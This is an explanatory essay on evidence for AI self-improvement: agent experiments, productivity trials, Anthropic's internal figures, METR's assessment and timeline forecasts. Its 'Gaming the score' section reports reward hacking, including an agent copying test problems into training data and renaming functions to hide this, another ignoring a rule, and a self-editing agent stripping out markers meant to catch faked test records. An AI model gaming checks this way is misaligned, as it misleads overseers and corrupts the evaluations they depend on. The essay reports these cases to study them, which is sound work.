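AI does much worse on real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Faisal also reports calculations by the investor Ramez Naam from data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. On METR's trend, the figures would be about 11 hours and five hours, respectively.

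If that gap stayed the same size, it would delay automation but not prevent it. A 41-fold gap is between five and six doublings, which take about a year and a half at the current pace. The delay would be longer if progress is slower on real work than on METR's tasks.

### AI working on its own machinery

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, was an early example of AI making its own development more efficient. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each change, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve achieved a 23% speedup in one of the calculations used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

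This is a feedback loop, because the models in AlphaEvolve helped to train their own successors, but it is a weak one. If ten generations of Gemini each cut training time by another 1%, the total reduction would be less than 10%. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code, including the tools it uses to read and change files. It is built around an existing language model, so it can improve faster than a system that has to train a new one. It keeps an archive of working versions and can build on any of them, so a change that looks useless at first may still lead to a better version. Over 80 rounds, its score on a test of fixing real software rose from 20% to 50%.

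The experiment also partly tested for recursive gain. When the original agent did all the rewriting, the agents improved less than when improved agents did it. This makes sense because rewriting an agent is a programming task, which a better programmer should do better. The result doesn't show that the same would happen with research skills that depend less on writing code.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested a similar loop on AI research. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and works at two levels:

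1. A research agent tries to improve programs in several areas of AI research, such as training models. It has a fixed amount of money to spend on each task.
2. A hidden test grades the solutions the agent chooses.
3. A second agent reads the results and rewrites the first agent's code.
4. The system keeps the new version only if its average grade is higher, and the next rewrite starts from there.

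Because the budget is fixed, a higher grade reflects a better way of doing research, not more spending. The hidden test prevents the research agent from optimizing directly for the score that determines whether the system keeps the agent.

In an eight-day run, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The seven included a new way of choosing which solution to work on next and better ways of managing the agent's memory. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

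The best of 99 attempts could get a high grade by chance, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that weren't used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-designed one on all four. Some of the largest gains came on a benchmark that involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a task unlike any used in the selection.

But the main run didn't test whether the improved agent was better at making improvements, because Weco's human-designed agent did all the rewriting. When Srikanth and colleagues had one of the new agents do the rewriting instead, it also found improvements, but the results varied too much to show whether it was better at this than the human-designed agent.

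AIDE² also left the language models unchanged and improved only the code around them, known as the harness. Ord argues that such gains eventually run out unless the model improves too. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes one way to use agents' work to improve the model. The method creates many post-training tasks, records how agents carry them out, and trains a model on the records to do post-training itself. Such a model could help train its successor, but the gain would be recursive only if the successor were a better trainer.

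### AI helping people

Until AI can do all the research, its effect on the speed of research depends partly on how much it helps human researchers. METR tested this kind of help in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

In one trial, developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Even after finishing, they believed AI had saved them 20%. The trial covered a small group working on familiar, complicated code, with models that are now almost two years old. Its most lasting lesson may be that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

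METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

Many developers in the follow-up didn't want to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to save the most time, a problem that got worse as AI became more useful. The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit of AI, and METR decided to change the trial's design. Any later trial will have the same problem, because the developers who benefit most from AI are the least likely to agree to work without it.

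METR's *Notes* describe another attempt to measure the effect, by estimating time savings from 5,305 records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The records cover ordinary work with current tools, but nobody did the same tasks without AI for comparison.

### Research judgement

A researcher who can run any experiment still has to decide which ones are worth running. AI systems that chose badly would waste the limited compute available for experiments, however quickly they worked.

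One part of judgement is predicting which of two ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of research ideas and the results of experiments comparing them. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and let it search for relevant papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it chose the better idea 77% of the time.

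On a smaller set of language-processing ideas, the system scored 64% and human experts scored 49%. Outscoring the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because they did no better than guessing. But predicting results is hard for everyone, so even modest accuracy could be useful. If a company tests only the idea in each pair that such a system rates higher, and the system is right 64% of the time, the company will test the better idea in 64 of 100 experiments, instead of the 50 it would get by guessing.

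Models without the extra training did much worse, and one of them, OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. The trained system learned from thousands of past results, and a completely new area of research wouldn't have any.

Choosing what to study seems harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models chose the same proposal as experts from each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, they scored around 50%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below that.

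The test is too small to show whether models are getting worse. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best original score is barely distinguishable from guessing. But the rerun gives no sign that models' research judgement has improved along with their large recent gains in mathematics and programming.

METR found a similar weakness in its November update when it asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The update contains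 few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

Experience still helps with some practical problems too. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Designing useful tests is one of the things AI does worst in these results. That could be a problem for the whole self-improvement loop, because an AI that improves itself needs new tests as it outgrows the old ones.

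### Gaming the score

A system that works towards a score may find ways to raise it without doing the task better, which researchers call reward hacking. PostTrainBench prohibited agents from training a model on the test questions. A separate AI checked their code and found 23 cases of rule-breaking among five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the benchmark, committed 12 of them in 84 runs. In one case, it copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, which made the copying harder to notice.

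Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, noted early in one run that it wasn't allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. About four and a half hours later, after several failed training runs, it did so anyway. The rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see.

If a run broke the rules, Rank and colleagues gave it the untrained model's score, so the cheating they caught didn't raise the averages. But their AI judge may have missed some cases.

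Undetected cheating would do more damage in a self-improvement loop than in a single test, because the system would keep the cheating version and build on it. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave an early example of cheating in such a loop. Its developers wanted to stop the agent from inventing records of tests it hadn't run, so they added markers to its records to detect it. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers.

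A loop can also reduce cheating if it selects agents on results they can't see. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often their agents cheated when writing fast code for AI chips, a kind of task that played no part in the selection. The original agent cheated 55% of the time, the human-designed agent 39%, and the agent selected by the loop 32%. The rate may have fallen because an agent that learns to exploit the visible score does badly on a hidden one. But 32% is still far too high for research that nobody checks.

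### Fixed tests and the cost of checking

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% work on problems a computer can score, using a target such as a set of software tests or a list of correct answers. Each round therefore takes few resources, but the evidence is limited to skills that have such a target. The paper also found that the procedure for making improvements is almost always a fixed program, which the system does not improve.

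Where the procedure can change, finding out whether a change helped takes many long runs. In AIDE², Srikanth and colleagues completed three runs with the same method, and these kept seven, two and four rewrites. If this much variation is normal and a new improver produces 50% more successful rewrites, researchers would need about 20 runs with each improver, old and new, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each run would take eight days if the main run is typical. To detect a 10% improvement, they would need more than 500 runs with each improver.

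Three runs are too few to measure the variation well, and the number of successful rewrites is a crude measure of progress. But the calculation shows why one or two runs can't answer the question. Small gains are the hardest to detect, although a series of them could add up to a large one.

More sensitive measures would reduce the compute needed for testing. So would a good way of predicting which changes will work. *RSI-Anything* (2026) proposes adding this to the loop by having an AI model predict the effects of possible changes, to help decide which ones to test. This could save a lot of compute if the predictions are accurate, but the system would still need tests to compare its predictions with real results.

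Improvements to the largest models would take much more time and compute to test. A change to an agent's harness can be tested in hours, while a change to pretraining may need a run that lasts months. Only AI companies have enough compute to do such experiments repeatedly.

### How far the gains have compounded

The survey by Wu and colleagues compares self-improvement studies by whether they use independent tests, control each system's resources, check that gains carry over to new tasks and follow the system for several rounds. AIDE² meets these standards better than most. It kept finding improvements under a fixed budget, and they carried over to new tasks. The survey also warns that separate changes can interfere with one another. AIDE² shows signs of this, since a version from the middle of the run did better than the final version on two of the four outside benchmarks.

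The run doesn't show acceleration. The first two successful rewrites came within six attempts, and the other five took another 79. One would expect this slowdown if easy improvements run out while the improver stays the same. Progress could follow a different pattern if each improved agent did the next rewrite, but nobody has tested this over enough rounds and repeated runs to find out.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is the best evidence among these experiments that an improved agent can also be better at making further improvements. Its gains came from changes to a coding agent's harness, while the language model stayed the same. None of these experiments shows a series of models in which each is measurably better than the last at producing its successor.

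## Measurements inside AI companies

The companies that build the largest models have a series of models in which each one helped to produce the next, which the outside experiments did not have. In 2026 they published some figures on how much of the development work AI does and how quickly their models are improving. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which also let METR examine its internal records.

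### What Anthropic counts

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main body of software. Alphabet put AI's share of Google's new code at 50% in 2026.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of that code instantly. That frees 40% of their time, so they can do the same work at most 1.67 times as fast.

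Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. The company says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. By Anthropic's measure, the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

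The 26% figure bears more directly on self-improvement than a count of code does, because it covers research and not just programming. The level is still modest, since research would be only about 1.35 times as fast if AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The rise within five months is more striking, though the easiest work probably moved to AI first.

Anthropic also tests its models on research tasks. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

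In another, more open-ended test, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The test measured how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

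Anthropic has less evidence about judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, then asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the answers. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. These numbers show improvement between models, but they can't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had done badly.

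### What eight times as much code implies

A better measure of AI's effect on researchers is labour uplift, the factor by which they would have to work faster without AI to produce as much as they do with it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an uplift of four means a company would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did all their work four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.

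Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the labour uplift that an eightfold rise in code implies. In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, with equal weights. If only code increases, the uplift is

U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI.

The answer hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. Kwa used the same kind of production function that economists use for labour and compute:

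| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup in coding needed for eight times as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

At a low elasticity, faster coding soon leaves researchers waiting on other work, so they spend less time on code and would produce eight times as much of it only if AI made coding extremely fast. At a high elasticity, they move most of their time into coding, so a smaller speedup is enough. These effects nearly cancel out when code output increases about eightfold.

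The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as before, which is doubtful, partly because AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI-assisted code at Anthropic is 1.83 times as long for the same work, the increase in code after adjusting for length is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to around 2.

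People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on it, so counting it as four years of saved work would exaggerate its value. Redwood Research had earlier guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would have very low value.

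Kwa's central estimate is a labour uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone. Help with reading, planning or analysis would raise it. Other METR staff disagree with parts of the analysis. Research also needs compute, so a labour uplift of 2.5 speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. In a model by Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, research output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute unchanged, that uplift makes research about 1.7 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

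### What staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that, on work they would have done anyway, Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and Redwood Research considered a fourfold labour uplift very unlikely.

Staff surveys measure impressions, which can be badly wrong, as METR's early trial showed. People may also confuse speed with value. Doing a task ten times as fast adds little value if the task was barely worth doing. METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI in technical work, and they reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work.

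Anthropic used such a survey in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and judged the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that the model couldn't automate research.

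Another way to measure uplift is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to reach the result that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup.

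This design avoids two problems with earlier studies, because nobody has to work without AI and participants can't switch to less valuable tasks. But the pilot covers only one task, which has a clear score. It also compares two AI models, so 1.8 is the gain from a newer model, not the total effect of AI.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's records

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR carried out the most thorough outside study of an AI company's progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models.

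METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was also preparing to sell its shares to the public.

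METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Not everyone on the team agreed, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

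The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The result falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

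### A jump or a lasting change of pace

A single large advance can look like faster progress. Mythos Preview was a big step up from Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that this was a one-off jump, followed by the old rate of improvement. But METR also had scores for newer, unreleased models that Anthropic used internally, and those scores make it less plausible that a single jump explains the faster progress.

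The online commenter dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would still be an acceleration, but a weaker one than the headline figure.

Benchmarks can also miss the skills that matter most for self-improvement. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an unreleased system, Model 2, which the company found noticeably more useful than Mythos 5 for internal work. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2's AECI score was only 1.5 points higher, and guesses that Anthropic had not given it a broad range of general skills. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further improvement harder to detect.

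### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the current speedup, perhaps about 80%, but says this is very uncertain. Other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff did not agree on an answer. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that AI had let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Running more experiments doesn't always lead to more discoveries, because the additional experiments can all fail.

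The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's progress may instead have doubled in speed in late 2025 because of the same advance that had sped up OpenAI earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. If AI had added a second doubling across the industry, progress at the frontier should be about four times as fast as before 2024, but it is not that fast.

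This is a good explanation for the start of Anthropic's acceleration, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why the faster pace has lasted, if gains from a new training method shrink as researchers use up the easy improvements. METR credits AI with most of the current pace. Its reasons could help decide between the two explanations, but they are not public.

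### What Anthropic removed

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that had informed METR's conclusions, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and its stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

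Outsiders therefore have to trust METR more than they would an ordinary scientific study. They can check its reasoning about AECI, where the evidence is mixed, but not about causes. METR did say publicly that the redactions mattered, even though such criticism could lead companies to deny it access in future. Much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

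METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR reached a conclusion.

### Anthropic's own warning line

The estimate also matters to Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the company's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

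In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had made its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the report, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was slightly below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

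METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

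These measurements are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to have much scientific meaning. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy attaches consequences to a particular number.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

Doubling the rate of overall progress requires software progress to more than double if training compute keeps growing at the same rate, because models improve through both. If software and compute each used to supply half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast. If software used to supply two-thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not have caused the whole acceleration.

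If labour and experiment compute matter equally, and only labour increases, research speeds up by the square root of the factor by which labour grows. Making research two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster research uses up easy discoveries sooner. Hiring and new chips used to make up for the increasing difficulty, but they can't do so at double the old pace, so labour uplift has to keep growing just to keep progress at the faster pace. For example, suppose software is improving 2.5 times as fast as before, which at first takes an uplift of 2.5², or about 6. If the extra progress then makes discoveries take 25% more research effort than they otherwise would, the necessary uplift rises to (2.5 × 1.25)², or almost 10.

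Cotra estimates the uplift at about ten, but says it could be much higher or lower. An uplift of ten would be like letting each researcher do ten days of work every day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of each other's work.

Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. This is similar to Cotra's estimate, but people's impressions of their own speed are a poor check on it. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

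Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is much lower than Cotra's estimate of ten, and timing can explain only part of the difference. Kwa's estimate covers coding in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's covers all research work in October. Both can be right only if newer models and help with other tasks together raised the uplift fourfold in a few months. If the uplift was much smaller than ten, something other than labour must have contributed to the acceleration.

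### The contribution of research compute

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that research compute is the missing contributor to that acceleration. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, which leaves open whether Anthropic used more compute for research.

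Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which research becomes 3^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast if AI triples effective labour and compute stays the same. If the company also triples its research compute, research speeds up by a further factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, making it three times as fast overall.

In this model, labour accounts for 55% of the combined speedup and compute for 45%, measured in logarithms so that the contributions add up. Splitting METR's guess of 80% in the same proportions attributes about 44% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% comes from the factors METR had already separated from AI.

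Extra compute also greatly reduces the labour uplift in Cotra's calculation. The table uses the version in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, and leaves out the effect of discoveries becoming harder to make.

| Speedup in software progress | Uplift needed if experiment compute stays on its old trend | Uplift needed if experiment compute is twice its old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 2 |
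| 2.5 times | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 3 times | 9 | 4.5 |

The second column of uplifts is much easier to reconcile with Kwa's estimate. But Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a company should do to get the most research for its money. Anthropic has not published figures that would show whether it did this.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, against three- to fourfold at OpenAI, so Anthropic could afford more chips. OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that runs coding AI shows that a company can change how it uses chips within months. But those chips run AI workers instead of experiments, which could leave less compute for testing ideas.

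Chips might also become more expensive as a company uses more of them, since Anthropic would have to buy scarce chips or take them from customers and training to expand research. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports a calculation that allows for this, in which AI's part of the combined speedup would reach 80% only if each doubling of research compute made additional compute about 2.5 times as expensive.

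METR might reasonably count the extra chips as an effect of AI, because they would have been less useful without AI-assisted researchers. Under that definition, 80% could be right. But a software intelligence explosion has to run on a roughly constant stock of chips. If 45% of the combined speedup came from giving research more compute, that part could continue only until the company ran out of chips to move from other work.

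### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI has also published evidence on how well its models predict text before any reinforcement learning. The standard measure is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model's loss is 0.69 if it always gives the correct token a probability of 50%, and 0.51 if it always gives it 60%.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released on 22 November 2026, records the losses of the company's pretrained models on samples of its own code that the models had not been trained on. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

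Standard scaling laws predict the opposite, that steady growth in compute makes the loss fall more and more slowly. If every tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of the remaining avoidable loss, and that loss starts at 1, the first increase lowers it by 0.1, the next by 0.09 and the one after by 0.081.

Bigger training runs alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold faster fall in loss. The compute used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. Each further fivefold increase lowers the loss by no more than the one before, so a sevenfold faster fall would take at least seven such increases a year, multiplying compute by 5⁷, or about 78,000. A company might postpone a large training run and then catch up all at once, but that jump would be far smaller.

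Better algorithms or better data are more plausible causes, and AI may have helped with both. The choice of test could matter too. If OpenAI began training its models on more code, they would improve faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. If the test samples include AI-written code, that code might also be easier for a related AI to predict. The recent period is also short, so one unusually good model could greatly change the calculated rate.

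The loss record is important evidence against the idea that pretraining had stopped improving. It also supports METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, since it comes from another company and doesn't depend on the same benchmarks. But a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't mean that AI research is seven times as fast, because models with similar losses, such as GPT-4o and o3, can have very different abilities. It's also impossible to tell from the record how much of the improvement came from AI.

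### Whether the loop sustains itself

An AI company could double its pace of progress without having a self-sustaining loop of improvement. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had expected, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

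He considers each link in the loop separately. A moderate rise in AI capability seems to have brought a large rise in research labour, so the link from capability to research labour is much stronger than he had thought. The extra labour also seems to have sped up research without an immediate shortage of compute. This is evidence against the most severe bottlenecks, though one could still appear later. Some recent advances, such as those from reinforcement learning, may have required less research effort than expected, which slightly strengthens the link from research to capability.

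The second of these conclusions depends on whether compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone could at most double research speed. Cotra's estimate that software is improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast would rule out that value if experiment compute had stayed on trend. If Tadepalli is right that it rose too, a severe bottleneck remains possible. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). That could be because Anthropic has more chips to give its researchers.

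Cotra's estimate can also be compared with Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. To reach it, research effort must rise by about 15% for each point on the capabilities index, or by about 7% if software efficiency improves tenfold a year. According to dprkay, METR's current trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year. At that rate, research effort would have to rise about 57-fold in a year to meet the higher threshold, or about sevenfold to meet the lower one.

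A tenfold labour uplift would pass the lower threshold if it had all appeared within one year and research needed only labour. If experiment compute matters as much as labour and stays on its old trend, the same uplift raises research effort only about threefold, which is below both thresholds. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's index may not match the one Cunningham and colleagues used, and the uplift is uncertain. On these numbers, AI is speeding up research at Anthropic a great deal, but the company still needs growing inputs from outside the loop to keep progress accelerating.

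## Forecasts and expert judgement

The figures from Anthropic describe progress up to October 2026. People can only forecast whether the company's AI will soon need fewer inputs from outside the loop. A forecaster can weigh evidence on every step of the argument, including steps that nobody has measured well, and turn it into a probability that others can check later. But forecasting doesn't produce new evidence about AI. If ten people read the same report and all predict earlier dates as a result, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the report itself.

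A single outcome is also weak evidence about who forecasts well. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, AI Futures Project founder Daniel Kokotajlo gave a better than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%. Suppose a reader trusts them equally at first and treats Kokotajlo's figure as 50%. If the explosion happens by then, the odds that Kokotajlo had the better forecast rise to 5 to 2, and if it doesn't, the odds in Erdil's favour rise only to 8 to 5.

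### The AI Futures Project's November update

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described in detail how AI could take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The AI Futures Project has since published regular forecasts. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave new estimates for two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher.** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
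- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI.** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

All of them now think the first will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They see a 35–65% chance that the second will arrive before 2028.

This change was sudden, because in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported dates only slightly earlier than before. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

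METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the minds of Lifland and colleagues more than anything else. They take METR's figure of a doubled pace of progress, attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and estimate that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, with the share measured in logarithms). Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

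They then estimated when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in how much of Anthropic's research work is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
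| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the project's full model, keeping only results that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

The six methods give similar dates, but most of them depend on the same few months of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than six independent methods would give. If 80% is still due to AI, METR's low and high multiples of 1.3 and 3 would change the 1.7 to about 1.2 or 2.4. At 1.2, much of the surprise that prompted the update would disappear.

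Some of the methods could also give dates that are too late. Extending the recent trend in research taste, for example, assumes that more automation won't speed up progress further. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn their main conclusions.

### When capable AI might arrive

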